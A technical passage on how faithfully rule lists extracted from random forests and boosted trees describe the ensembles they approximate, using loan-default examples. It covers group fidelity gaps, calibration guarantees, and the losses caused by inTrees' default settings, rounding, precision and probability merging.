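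Measuring fidelity on later data can reveal a change in the mix of applicants. Suppose the rules agree with the ensemble on 80% of applicants under 25 and on 96.7% of everyone else. If 10% of applicants are under 25, overall fidelity is 95%. If the lender then launches a student loan and that share rises to 30%, fidelity falls to 91.7%, although neither the rules nor the ensemble has changed. A recession that makes the same kinds of applicants default more often would lower the accuracy of both models but leave fidelity unchanged, so steady fidelity does not show that the ensemble still predicts defaults well.

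### Gaps between groups

In a test of 1,000 applicants, the figures before the student loan could arise like this:

| | Applicants | Ensemble flags | Rules flag | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 25 and over | 900 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 96.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 95% |

Applicants under 25 make up a tenth of the total and account for 40% of the disagreements, so when overall fidelity is 95%, fidelity within this group is 80%. Fidelity within a group can be as low as 1 − (1 − *F*)/*s*, where *F* is overall fidelity and *s* is the group's share of the cases. Here that minimum is 50%. The 80% estimate is imprecise because it is based on 100 applicants, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%.

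The table also shows that the ensemble flags 25% of the younger applicants and 5% of the others, while the rules flag 5% of both. Someone who checked the rules for age discrimination would find none. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in this comparison depends on the direction of the disagreements. The difference in flag rates between two groups changes by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where a missed flag counts as −1, an extra flag as +1 and an agreement as 0. Here all 20 disagreements among younger applicants are missed flags, an average error of −20 points, while the 30 among the others cancel out. If 10 of those 20 had been extra flags instead, fidelity for younger applicants would still be 80%, but the rules would show the ensemble's 20-point difference correctly. A validator who wants to use rules to check for discrimination should therefore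 compare the rules' flag rates with the ensemble's in each group, as well as measuring fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in four data sets, on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They fitted small decision trees to the predictions of logistic regressions and neural networks, none of which received the sex or race variable. For neural networks, the gaps were:

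| Data set | Groups | Worst-off group, points below overall fidelity | Average gap between groups, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 5 (race) | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The bar-exam result stands out but is also the most exposed to chance, because the lowest of five figures tends to look too low, just as the best of 50 rule lists looks too good. Balagopalan and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging each group's fidelity over five repetitions before picking the lowest. In two of the eight combinations of data set and source model, the trees had their lowest fidelity for the largest group.

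Balagopalan and colleagues duplicated cases from the smaller groups until all groups were equally common, but this did not reliably close the gaps. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated 20,000 cases and explained the predictions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. The gap was at most 1.6 points when one group was only scarce in the training data, but reached 4.5 points when part of that group's range of values was missing. It was largest when an input predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. As they increased this difference, the gap for one neural network rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points. They chose the strength of each effect, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to real data. But on real income data with equal numbers of men and women, the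 gap was still 4.6 to 7.8 points.

A short rule list has a similar difficulty because it can cover only a few patterns. In the loan table, a rule that removed half of the disagreements among younger applicants would raise overall fidelity by one point. A rule that did the same for older applicants would raise it by 1.5 points, so a program that maximises overall fidelity would add the rule for older applicants first.

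Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use "fidelity" differently, to mean whether an explanation names the variables that matter to the model. In one test, they slightly altered every variable outside the explanation's top five and measured how much the prediction changed. The results differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, where chance would produce about two. A second test, which compared the top five with the known weights of a logistic regression, found differences in only 2 of 18, close to what chance would produce. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends this kind of research to text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". This design rules out other differences between the groups, which studies of loan or court records cannot do.

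None of the three studies of tabular data explained a tree ensemble. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that related work on such ensembles compared extracted rules by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. Some work, such as TE2Rules, does measure fidelity, but how much it differs between groups for rules from forests and boosted trees remains largely unknown.

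### Guarantees for single cases

The held-out cases that match a rule also form a group, and their fidelity indicates how far to trust that rule. Johansson and colleagues turn this idea into a method that attaches a probability of agreement to each prediction. Their source models are neural networks, but the method needs only the source model's predictions, so it would work for tree ensembles too. It has four steps:

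1. Set aside a third of the training data for calibration, and train the source model on the rest.
2. Fit a decision tree to the source model's predictions on the same two-thirds, with at least five cases in each leaf. The tree gives every case a score, which is the share of training cases in its leaf that the source model assigned to a given class, such as "default".
3. Run the calibration cases through both models, and record each case's score and the source model's class.
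4. For a new case, use these records to convert the score into a probability that the source model predicts "default". Do this twice, first adding the new case to the records as a "repay" and then as a "default". The two results form an interval.

The conversion in step 4 uses isotonic regression, which groups neighbouring scores so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The whole procedure is called Venn-Abers calibration. In the simplest case, the new applicant's leaf forms its own group. If the leaf holds 20 calibration cases and the ensemble flags 18 of them, the two results are 18/21 and 19/21, so the interval is 0.86 to 0.90. If it holds only four and the ensemble flags all of them, the interval is 0.80 to 1, which is wider because there is less evidence. Johansson and colleagues use *p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>) as a single estimate, where *p*<sub>0</sub>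 and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the lower and upper ends of the interval. This gives 0.86 and 0.83 in these examples, so it pulls the smaller leaf's estimate further towards one half.

In their case study, Johansson and colleagues extracted a tree from a network that predicts whether a molecule inhibits a certain liver enzyme. One rule in the tree has a single condition, a low value on a measure of solubility, and predicts no inhibition with an interval of 0.96 to 1. Another rule has an interval of 0.45 to 0.66, and they label it "indecisive". A reader can rely on the first rule as a description of the network, but not on the second.

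The guarantee concerns frequencies. Among cases with a stated probability of 0.9, the source model should predict the given class about 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't identify the other 10%, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they claim that a user knows exactly how good the approximation is for every case. It also depends on exchangeability, an assumption they leave implicit, which means that the new cases and the calibration cases must be as good as drawn at random from the same population. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007), which covers a related method, states the condition as independent draws from one distribution. The student loan would violate this assumption, and the lender would have to recalibrate on recent applications.

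On the 25 data sets, calibration cut the average overstatement of fidelity from six points to slightly below zero. The intervals were about four points wide on average. Calibration made the fidelity estimates more accurate but hardly changed fidelity itself, which was 88.2% with calibration and 88.3% without.

The method never abstains, and the average tree size fell from 41.8 to 29.4 because the trees were grown from fewer cases. Calibration also left less data for training the networks. Those trained on two-thirds of the cases had an accuracy of 79.9%, against 80.6% for networks trained on all of them. A validator with a finished ensemble would not lose training data this way, because new applications can serve for calibration.

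Conformal prediction leads to abstentions. The user picks a confidence level, say 95%, and the method returns a set of classes that contains the right one at least that often. For a fidelity guarantee, the right class is the one the ensemble predicts. If the set is "repay or default", the rules have in effect given no answer. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) describe the general trade-off, in which a classifier that declines more of the uncertain cases is right more often on the rest. For predicted amounts, *Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models* (2022) puts an interval in each leaf of a regression tree, and in the long run the source model's prediction falls inside it at the chosen rate.

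*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that the standard conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. The rules in the loan table would satisfy a marginal guarantee of 95% despite their 80% fidelity for younger applicants. Boström notes in lecture slides that one can guarantee the error level in each leaf separately, and advises against pruning the tree if the prediction sets are to stay small. Leaving the tree unpruned makes the rules longer, and guaranteeing each leaf separately takes more data. In the basic version of the method, a leaf needs at least 19 calibration cases before a 95% guarantee can exclude any class, so a tree with 30 leaves needs at least 570.

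Separate calibration for applicants under 25 would work in the same way, but it might only replace wrong predictions with missing ones. If the loan rules made no predictions for anyone under 25, their fidelity for the remaining applicants would be 96.7%, but the validator would have no rules for the group that the ensemble rejects most often.

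## Losses from shortened trees, omitted trees and rounded thresholds

Fidelity measures how often the rules and the ensemble disagree, but not why. Some of the disagreement arises at the start of extraction, when the program reads conditions off the trees. It may stop partway down each tree, skip some trees, or copy a threshold inexactly. A validator who has the ensemble can undo each step and measure how much disagreement it causes.

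### Cutting trees at a fixed depth

Suppose the program stops at a node that 200 past borrowers reach. In the full tree, one more test sends 130 of them to a leaf that predicts default and 70 to a leaf that predicts repayment. The rule from the shortened path covers all 200 and can give only one prediction. If that prediction is "default", it differs from the full tree's prediction for 70 of them, or 35%.

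A shortened rule can contradict the tree it came from and still agree with the forest. If the forest predicts default for 40 of those 70, the shortened rule agrees with it on 40, while the leaf it replaced agrees on only 30. This can happen because the lowest splits in a tree often reflect chance patterns in that tree's training sample, and the other trees outvote them.

Even when shortening introduces errors, the other trees can cancel them if the shortened trees still vote together and misclassify different borrowers. If each of 101 shortened trees had a 35% chance of misclassifying a borrower, independently of the rest, a majority would misclassify that borrower only about once in a thousand cases.

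The errors do not cancel when the trees share them. Imagine that 2% of loans have a guarantor, and that a guarantor makes an otherwise risky borrower safe. Testing for a guarantor near the root would barely improve the separation of good and bad loans, so most trees do it further down. A depth limit then removes the test from nearly all of them, and those trees misclassify the same borrowers, however many trees there are. Small groups are most at risk from this. In a rule list, errors cannot cancel at all, because a single rule decides each prediction.

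Deng's original description of inTrees sets no depth limit by default, but the R package takes conditions from only the top six levels of each tree. Six levels divide the data into at most 64 regions. A tree that splits 10,000 loans down to single cases needs at least 14 levels, and a region cut off at the sixth holds 156 loans on average. Deng's reasons for a limit are that the most informative splits tend to be near the top, that the program runs faster, and that the limit may keep out overfitted rules. Keeping out overfitted rules is a good reason if the rules are to replace the forest, but an overfitted split matters to a validator whenever it changes the forest's prediction.

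### Leaving out trees

The package also extracts conditions from only the first 100 trees by default, according to its manual, *Interpret Tree Ensembles* (Deng, Guan and Khotilovich, 2024). Mairhöfer and colleagues grew forests of 500 trees and kept this default, which implies that their inTrees rules came from a fifth of each forest. The depth limit probably mattered less in their study, because they stopped splitting at nodes with a tenth of the training data.

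In a random forest, the order of the trees carries no information, so the first 100 are in effect a random sample. If a share *p* of all *K* trees vote "default" for an applicant, the number of such votes among the first *m* trees has

$$\text{mean} = mp, \qquad \text{variance} = m\,p\,(1-p)\,\frac{K-m}{K-1}$$

For a sample of 100 trees out of 500 and *p* = 0.52, the mean is 52 votes and the standard deviation is 4.5. The mean is less than half a standard deviation above 50 votes, so the sample often has a different majority from the full forest. The table shows how often a smaller number of trees would reverse the full forest's decision if a coin toss settled ties.

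| Share of all 500 trees voting "default" | First 100 trees reverse the decision | First 300 trees reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 33% | 14% |
| 55% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 1% | almost never |

The effect of omitting trees on fidelity depends on how many applicants have close votes. If the majority were 52% for 6% of applicants and overwhelming for the rest, voting with 100 trees would lower fidelity by about two percentage points.

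These figures apply when the extracted trees vote. inTrees instead picks a few rules for a list, so ignoring 400 trees leaves it with fewer candidate rules. The first 100 trees of a forest usually contain much the same patterns as the other 400, so the loss may be small. Despite the missing trees, inTrees performed best overall on the classification benchmarks among the methods Mairhöfer and colleagues compared.

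Gradient boosting is different because later trees correct earlier ones. As a simplified example, suppose that an applicant's score starts at −1.5, the base score from the earlier loan example, and that each tree closes 1% of the remaining gap to 0.5. After 400 trees, the score is 0.46 and the probability is 61%. After 100 trees, the score is −0.23 and the probability is 44%, so the predicted class is "repay".

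The errors here all go one way, whereas omitting trees from a forest causes errors in both directions. Every applicant with a default probability between 50% and about 69% in the full model would drop below 50% and move from "default" to "repay", and nobody would move from "repay" to "default". Safer-than-average applicants would look riskier than in the full model but keep the same predicted class. A rule list built from the early trees does not add up scores, but it lacks the conditions that later trees introduced to handle exceptions.

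The manual's example for the boosting package gbm requests 400 trees with an interaction depth of 10, then extracts rules with the default settings, so at most a quarter of the trees contribute. The example also contains a commented-out line that would keep only the first 2,000 conditions. Activating it to save time would discard conditions from the later trees first.

XGBoost, another boosting program, grows one tree per class in each round when there are three classes. The inTrees conversion code in *R/XGB2LIST.R* (2024) counts these trees separately, so the first 100 trees cover only 33 complete rounds.

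### Dropping conditions from a rule

By default, inTrees drops a condition from a rule if doing so raises the rule's error by no more than five percentage points. For accurate rules, this limit is much looser than the 5% relative limit in Deng's worked example.

Suppose a rule that predicts repayment matches 100 past loans, two of which defaulted. Without one of its conditions, it matches 400 loans, of which 28 defaulted. The package accepts this rise in error from 2% to 7%, five percentage points, and drops the condition. A relative limit of 5% would have allowed an error of at most 2.1%. The 300 additional loans include 26 defaults. A forest is usually right on its training data and would flag most of those 26, but the shortened rule predicts that all of them will be repaid.

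The code always compares a shortened rule with the original, so all the removals together can raise the rule's error by at most five percentage points. This limit gives little protection when one outcome is rare. If only 4% of borrowers default, the code can remove a condition from a rule that predicts repayment with no errors, even if the shortened rule covers borrowers of average risk, because the error rises by only four points. It may keep removing conditions until one is left.

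A user has to raise the first two settings below for a larger or deeper ensemble. The others affect fidelity for ensembles of any size.

| Setting in inTrees | Default | Change for higher fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| `ntree` | first 100 trees | set to the total number of trees |
| `maxdepth` | top 6 levels | set to the depth of the deepest tree |
| `digits` | no rounding | leave as it is |
| `maxDecay` | error may rise by 0.05 | lower it, especially if one class is rare |
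| `typeDecay` | absolute rise in error | choose the relative rise if most rules are accurate |
| `minFreq` | rules must match 1% of cases | lower it if small groups matter |

Using deeper trees, or more of them, can take a lot of computation because the program has to test every condition on the training data before it selects any. One hundred trees with six levels give at most 6,400 conditions, whereas 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each give half a million.

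### Fixed cut points and short rules in SIRUS

SIRUS, one of the rule learners in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, deliberately uses coarse thresholds and short rules. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, designed it to produce nearly the same list when run on slightly different data. It keeps the rules that occur in the most trees of its own forest. In an ordinary forest, one tree might split debts at 39.8% of income and another at 40.3%, which would count as different rules. SIRUS therefore allows only nine cut points per variable, which divide the training cases into tenths.

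The trees have only two levels, so no rule has more than two conditions. With 100 variables, there are about 2,000 possible rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three. Bénard and colleagues argue that no program could stably select a few rules from ten billion.

Coarse cut points limit how well SIRUS can describe another model. If a source ensemble flags only applicants whose debts are in the highest 2%, the nearest cut SIRUS can make is at the highest 10%, so a rule with that cut would wrongly flag 8% of all applicants.

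Bénard and colleagues measured the share of variance in real outcomes that each model leaves unexplained. These are measures of accuracy, and lower is better. Their results make it possible to follow the losses from one restriction to the next:

| Data set | Ordinary forest | Forest with SIRUS's cut points | SIRUS, about 50 rules | SIRUS, tuned list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 (12 rules) |
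| Housing | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 (6 rules) |
| Machine | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 (9 rules) |
| Abalone | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 (8 rules) |

The source of the loss varies by data set. In the Machine data, on the performance of computer processors, rounding the cut points causes most of it. In the Housing data, the biggest loss comes from cutting the list from about 50 rules to six, and in the Abalone data, from replacing the forest with about 50 short rules. Bénard and colleagues write that rounding the cut points barely reduces accuracy except on one data set. This is accurate for five of the eight they tested, but the error also rose noticeably for Housing and Abalone.

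Allowing a third tree level changed the unexplained variance by at most 0.02 on any of the eight data sets when the list had about 50 rules. Depth therefore seems to matter little for SIRUS's accuracy, but it could still matter for fidelity.

### Rounded thresholds

Extraction programs often have an option to round thresholds such as 0.4046, which are awkward to read. inTrees rounds only on request. The R package CRE reuses some inTrees code but rounds to two digits by default (*R/extract_rules.R*, 2024). In a rule about debt as a share of income, rounding 0.4046 to 0.40 would change the test's result for applicants between the two values. If 2% of applicants fall within each percentage point of the debt share, this would affect about 0.9% of all applicants.

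The loss from rounding a threshold depends on the feature's units. Rounding to two decimals is harmless for income in euros and age in years. For a monthly interest rate stored as a fraction, however, a threshold of 0.004 becomes 0.00, and the condition "rate above 0.00" matches every borrower who pays interest.

inTrees has two settings called `digits`. During extraction, the setting changes the thresholds themselves. In the function that prints the finished list, the code in *R/presentRules.R* uses it to round only the frequencies and errors printed beside the rules. The extraction setting takes effect before the program measures or selects any rules, so a fidelity test of the finished list includes the loss. But if someone rounds the thresholds later, while copying the rules into a report, the printed rules are no longer the ones that passed the test. A validator should measure the fidelity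 of the rules exactly as the reader will see them.

### Cases that lie on a threshold

Programs differ in where they send a case whose value equals the threshold. In ranger, which Mairhöfer and colleagues used to grow their forests, values less than or equal to the threshold go left and larger ones go right, according to Debian's *treeInfo.Rd*. RDocumentation describes the same convention for RRF, the forest package in the inTrees examples. Bénard and colleagues write their rules with "<" and "≥" instead, so rewriting a ranger rule in that style moves cases equal to the threshold to the other side.

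The choice between "less than" and "at most" rarely matters in an ordinary forest, which places its thresholds halfway between two observed values. The test for two or more missed payments has a threshold of 1.5, and no borrower can have exactly 1.5 missed payments. But if someone rounds 1.5 to 2, "at most 1.5" becomes "at most 2", and every borrower with exactly two missed payments moves to the other side of the split. SIRUS's cut points can coincide with observed values, so for its rules the choice of sign can matter even without rounding.

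Differences in numerical precision can have the same effect. tidymodels' *Float precision at split boundaries* explains that XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost convert their data to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. R and most databases use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen. In 32 bits, 0.4 becomes roughly 0.400000006.

Suppose a boosted tree tests whether an applicant's debts are below 0.4 of income, and the applicant's debts are exactly 0.4. The boosting program stores both numbers in 32 bits as 0.400000006, so they are equal and the applicant fails the test. If a database applies the extracted rule, it compares a 64-bit 0.4 with 0.400000006, and the applicant passes. According to XGBoost's documentation, users of an exported model should therefore convert both the inputs and the thresholds to 32 bits and do any calculations in 32 bits.

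*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that scikit-learn reduces the input, but not the threshold, to 32 bits before comparing them, whereas ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, compares two numbers of the same type. According to *Issues when switching to float*, in the ONNX documentation, this difference matters more for trees than for many other models because a tree's prediction jumps at each threshold, while a prediction that varies smoothly with its inputs changes only slightly when an input does.

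Scaling the variables before they reach the trees can also send an applicant down the wrong branch, because dividing by a number and multiplying by its inverse can give results that differ in the last digit. An example from ONNX shows a model failing for this reason, though its author built it to fail. The risk is small for continuous variables, because very few applicants are within a ten-millionth of a threshold. It is greater for variables with a few repeated values, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because many applicants can share the threshold's exact value. In a large ensemble, a wrong branch in one tree usually leaves the predicted class unchanged, but in a short rule list a similar error can change the prediction.

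### Missing values

Boosted trees can handle applicants with missing information. For every split, XGBoost records which branch to use for cases that lack the value, as RDocumentation describes. A tree might send applicants with unknown debts down the same branch as those with high debts, because applicants with unknown debts often defaulted in the past.

inTrees loses this information. The code in *R/XGB2LIST.R* reads the branch for missing values and then deletes that column, and the manual contains code that does the same for gbm. When the package later checks which cases match a rule, R can't evaluate a comparison with a missing value, and the package treats the case as not matching. An applicant with unknown debts therefore matches neither "debts of 40% or less" nor "debts above 40%". The prediction comes from a rule that doesn't mention debts or, failing that, from the default rule.

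If 5% of applicants have unknown debts, and the ensemble flags them while the default rule predicts repayment, these disagreements alone could lower fidelity by up to five percentage points. Writing the condition as "debts above 40% or unknown" would prevent the loss. Random forests that accept only complete data do not have this problem.

The missing-value branches disappear without a warning, but some other failures are visible. The inTrees example for XGBoost stopped with an error when CRAN (2026), the main archive of R packages, checked it. Mairhöfer and colleagues report that CRAN removed the package in January 2026 because such problems remained unresolved, and they worked with an archived copy.

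### Undoing one step at a time

To find out which step causes a loss, a validator needs a complete version of the rules, with every path of every tree and the original thresholds, comparisons and missing-value branches. This version combines the trees' outputs exactly as the ensemble does, so it should agree with the ensemble on every test case. Kuhn maintains an R package that can help, since it writes each path to a leaf as a set of logical conditions. Another R package, tidypredict, rewrites models as formulas and has a function for this kind of check, which tidymodels recommends always running on XGBoost models.

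If the complete version disagrees with the ensemble anywhere, the error lies in the translation. The validator can look at whether the affected cases have missing values or lie on a threshold. Once the two agree, the validator can apply each restriction separately, then apply all of them and undo one at a time. For 1,000 applicants and a forest of 500 trees, the results might be:

| Restriction | Disagreements when applied alone | Disagreements removed when undone alone |
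|---|---|---|
| First 100 trees only | 15 | 8 |
| Top six levels only | 22 | 15 |
| Thresholds rounded to two decimals | 4 | 3 |

With all three restrictions in place, there are 33 disagreements. The first column sums to more than 33 and the second to only 26. For some applicants, the vote is so close that either dropping trees or shortening them is enough alone to reverse the decision. Restoring the missing trees does not correct these decisions while the depth limit remains, so a validator who only undoes each restriction separately would underestimate the losses from both.

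This test works on trees that still vote. Raising `ntree` and rebuilding an inTrees list would mix two effects, because the program could select different rules from the larger pool of candidates. To measure the loss from a dropped condition, the validator can compare each shortened rule with its original, keeping the prediction fixed, and examine the cases that match only the shortened rule. In the earlier example, these cases are the 300 additional loans, and the loss is the number of them that the ensemble flags.

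## Losses from combining votes and probabilities

A program can copy every path of every tree in an ensemble exactly and still predict a different class from the ensemble if it combines the trees' outputs differently. The table shows one applicant scored by a forest and one scored by a boosted model with a base score of zero.

| Model | Outputs of its three trees | Combined as the ensemble does | Combined another way |
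|---|---|---|---|
| Forest that averages | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | average 0.57, "default" | one vote in three, "repay" |
| Gradient boosting | 1.8, −0.8, −0.8 | sum 0.2, probability 0.55, "default" | average of converted probabilities 0.49, "repay" |

### Averages and votes

Rules that vote can reverse the decision of a forest that averages probabilities, because a vote ignores how far each tree's probability is from one half. The same mismatch arises if the forest votes and the rules average.

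With two classes, averaging and voting can give different predictions only if the average probability of "default" lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If fewer than half of the trees vote "default", those trees give it a probability of at most 1 and the others at most 0.5, so the average stays below 0.75. The lower limit follows in the same way. A validator can therefore count the test cases in this range to get an upper limit on the loss, without inspecting individual trees.

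In practice the loss is often zero. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, trained 30 forests on each of 27 data sets with scikit-learn's default settings, then rounded each tree's output to 0 or 1 and took a majority vote. This left 100.00% of the forests' predictions unchanged on every data set. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until each leaf holds training cases of only one class, where the data allow it, so nearly all trees give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When every tree does so, the average probability equals the share of votes. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) makes the same point about trees that classify all their training cases perfectly.

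The exception was a data set on sepsis, where only 13% of the trees' outputs were exactly 0 or 1. Rounding still changed no predictions, because more than 90% of the outputs were above 0.85 or below 0.15.

In forests with shallow trees or large leaves, such as those of Obregon and of Mairhöfer and colleagues, the leaves often hold both classes, like those of the small loan tree. Such forests are common in studies of rule extraction, but the results of Kalman and Moscovich do not cover them.

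Averaging the trees' probabilities and counting their votes can give the same class but different probabilities. If all 500 trees of a forest give an applicant a default probability of 0.6, the average is 0.6 but the share of votes for default is 1. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) reports that the two methods give almost exactly the same classifications, but that averaging gives smoother probabilities. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) notes that it is not obvious why a share of votes should estimate a class probability at all. A validator who compares probabilities needs to know whether the forest outputs the average or the share of votes.

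### Scores and the base score

Boosted trees contribute to the log-odds, and their contributions add up only on that scale. In the example, the scores of 1.8, −0.8 and −0.8 sum to 0.2, which corresponds to a probability above one half. If the logistic function is applied to each score first, the resulting probabilities are 0.86, 0.31 and 0.31, and their average is 0.49, which is below one half. The function compresses large scores more than small ones, so it has to be applied after the scores are added.

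Omitting the base score also changes predictions. In the earlier loan model the base score is −1.5, so a program that adds up only the trees' scores makes every total 1.5 too high. Every applicant with a default probability between 18% and 50% in the full model would move from "repay" to "default", and nobody would move the other way.

According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the program has been able to estimate the base score from the training outcomes since version 2.0.0. XGBoost reports this score as a probability in a model like this one. A reported value of 0.5 means a score of zero, so leaving it out does no harm. A reported value of 0.18 means a score of about −1.5. Leaving that out makes the total about 1.5 too high, and adding 0.18 to the trees' scores without converting it back makes the total about 1.7 too high.

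XGBoost also accepts a separate starting score for each case, which overrides the common one. A lender could use this to start a new model from an old model's score for each applicant. Two applicants who reach the same leaf in every tree could then get different predictions, and rules extracted from those trees could not distinguish them without the old model's score as an extra input.

Deng's inTrees avoids these errors by discarding the leaf values, but it also loses the information about how much each leaf adds to the total.

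### Thresholds other than one half

A lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan should turn down anyone with a default probability above 25%. If the ensemble uses this threshold but the rules' classes were set with a threshold of 50%, the ensemble and the rules disagree on every applicant in between. In the small loan tree, these are the 80 borrowers in leaf B, whose default probability is 35%. They make up 8% of the total, so fidelity would be at most 92% even if the rules copied the tree exactly.

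Counting votes instead of averaging probabilities increases the loss. If three trees each give "default" a probability of 35%, the average is above a 25% threshold, but no tree votes for "default". Agreement at a 50% threshold is therefore weak evidence of agreement at 25%, unless the leaves are pure.

If the rules include probabilities as well as classes, a user can apply the new threshold to them directly, but only coarsely. The loan tree's rules have only four possible probabilities, 5%, 20%, 35% and 70%, so raising the threshold from 36% to 69% changes none of their predictions. An ensemble with many different probabilities would flag fewer and fewer applicants as the threshold rose.

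### One probability per rule

An ensemble of three trees with four leaves each can produce up to 64 different probabilities, one for each combination of leaves, while a list of four rules can produce at most four. Suppose one rule assigns a 0.70 probability of default to applicants whose ensemble probabilities range from 0.52 to 0.95. The rule and the ensemble both flag all of these applicants, so class fidelity for the group is 100%. But a loan officer who has time to review only those with ensemble probabilities above 0.80 cannot use the rule to find them.

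The single number may also be a poor estimate when few training cases match the rule. Many methods use the frequency of real outcomes among those cases, so if only five past loans match and all five defaulted, the rule's default probability is 1.0.

Smoothing corrects for this by adding imaginary cases to the count. The simplest version, Laplace smoothing, adds one case of each class, which turns 5/5 into 6/7, or 0.86. With 500 defaults out of 500, the result is 0.998, so the correction shrinks as the number of cases grows.

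### How RuleCOSI+ searches

*RuleCOSI+* uses unsmoothed frequencies, and its search favours rules whose frequencies are extreme. After joining the rules of one tree with those of the next, it keeps a merged rule only if enough training cases match it and a large enough share of them, for example 95%, have the outcome it predicts. It then selects the rules with the highest shares, including those that reach 100% by luck in small groups, and removes the cases they match.

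Next, the program decides whether to drop a condition by using a pessimistic estimate of the rule's error, the upper end of a Wilson interval with *z* = 1.15. For a rule with no errors in five cases, this estimate is 21%. The rule still gets a probability of 1.0, because the estimate affects only its conditions. Finally, the program keeps the new rules only if they do better on the training data than those from the previous round, and it stops early if they make no mistakes on that data.

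### How RCProb estimates probabilities

RCProb keeps this sequence of merging, selecting and shortening but estimates probabilities differently. Obregon combines an estimate based on the rule's separate conditions with one based on the cases that match the whole rule.

The first estimate starts with smoothed frequencies for each class *y* and each condition *a*:

$$p(y)=\frac{N_y+\eta}{N+C\eta}, \qquad p(a\mid y)=\frac{N_{a,y}+\eta}{N_y+2\eta}$$

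*N* is the number of training cases, *N<sub>y</sub>* the number in class *y*, *N<sub>a,y</sub>* the number of those that meet condition *a*, and *C* the number of classes. The constant *η* is 1 in the main tests. The program then combines the conditions with naive Bayes, a method that treats them as independent within each class:

$$p_{NB}(y\mid r)\;\propto\; p(y)\prod_{a\in r}p(a\mid y)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to sum to 1 over the classes. The program stores the logarithms of these frequencies, so it can score a merged rule by adding stored numbers, without going through the training data again.

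The second estimate starts from the outcomes of the *N<sub>r</sub>* training cases that match the rule and pulls them towards a prior *π<sub>r</sub>*, which comes from the class distributions in the ensemble's leaves:

$$p_{E}(y\mid r)=\frac{N_{r,y}+\tau\,\pi_r(y)}{N_r+\tau}$$

With *τ* = 5, the value in the main tests, the prior counts as much as five training cases. The rule's final probability is a mixture whose weights depend on how many cases match:

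$$\hat p(y\mid r)=\lambda_r\,p_{NB}(y\mid r)+(1-\lambda_r)\,p_{E}(y\mid r), \qquad \lambda_r=\frac{N_r}{N_r+n_0}$$

The constant *n*<sub>0</sub> is 50, so a rule that matches 50 cases gives both estimates equal weight.

One of the test data sets records whether freezing removed patients' warts. In one training sample of 72 patients, treatment failed for 33, including all six who were over 50. RuleCOSI+ turns this into the rule "if the patient is over 50, treatment fails" and states a probability of 1.0. RCProb finds the same rule and proceeds as follows:

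1. The smoothed share of failures is 34/74, or 0.46. The smoothed share of patients over 50 is 7/35, or 0.20, among the failures and 1/41, or 0.024, among the successes.
2. Naive Bayes combines these into a failure probability of 0.87.
3. The six matching patients and a prior of about 0.88 give 0.95.
4. Six cases give naive Bayes a weight of 6/56, or 0.11, and the mixture is 0.94.

### What merging does to the ensemble's probabilities

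When RCProb merges two rules, it multiplies their priors class by class and rescales the result. If one leaf gives a default probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the merged prior is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6}{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}=0.86$$

A forest would average the two and get 0.70. Multiplication treats the leaves as independent evidence, although the trees of a forest learn from largely the same data. The gap grows with the number of trees. Ten leaves of 0.6 give a rescaled product of 0.98, while their average is still 0.6. The predicted class can also change. With leaves of 0.02, 0.75 and 0.75, the average is 0.51 but the rescaled product is 0.16.

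Multiplication is the more natural choice for gradient boosting, because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. In the opening example, the rescaled product of 0.86, 0.31 and 0.31 is 0.55, exactly the probability the boosted model gives. The calculation would still have to include any nonzero base score once.

The merging step has a limited effect on the finished rules, because the prior's weight falls quickly as more cases match. For a rule with five matching cases, the weight is 45%, so a prior of 0.86 instead of 0.70 raises the stated probability by about seven percentage points. With 50 matching cases, the weight is under 5% and the difference is less than one point. RCProb's probabilities therefore come mostly from real outcomes. The prior carries some information from the ensemble, but only rules with few matching cases retain much of it.

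As more cases match a rule, their outcomes become better evidence, but the mixture gives them less weight and naive Bayes more. Suppose 450 of the lender's 1,000 past loans match a rule with two conditions, and 180 of these, or 40%, defaulted. If either condition alone would match the same 450 loans, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gives a default probability of 0.66. Naive Bayes has a weight of 0.9 in the mixture, so the rule's estimate is about 0.64, even though the lender has good evidence for 0.40.

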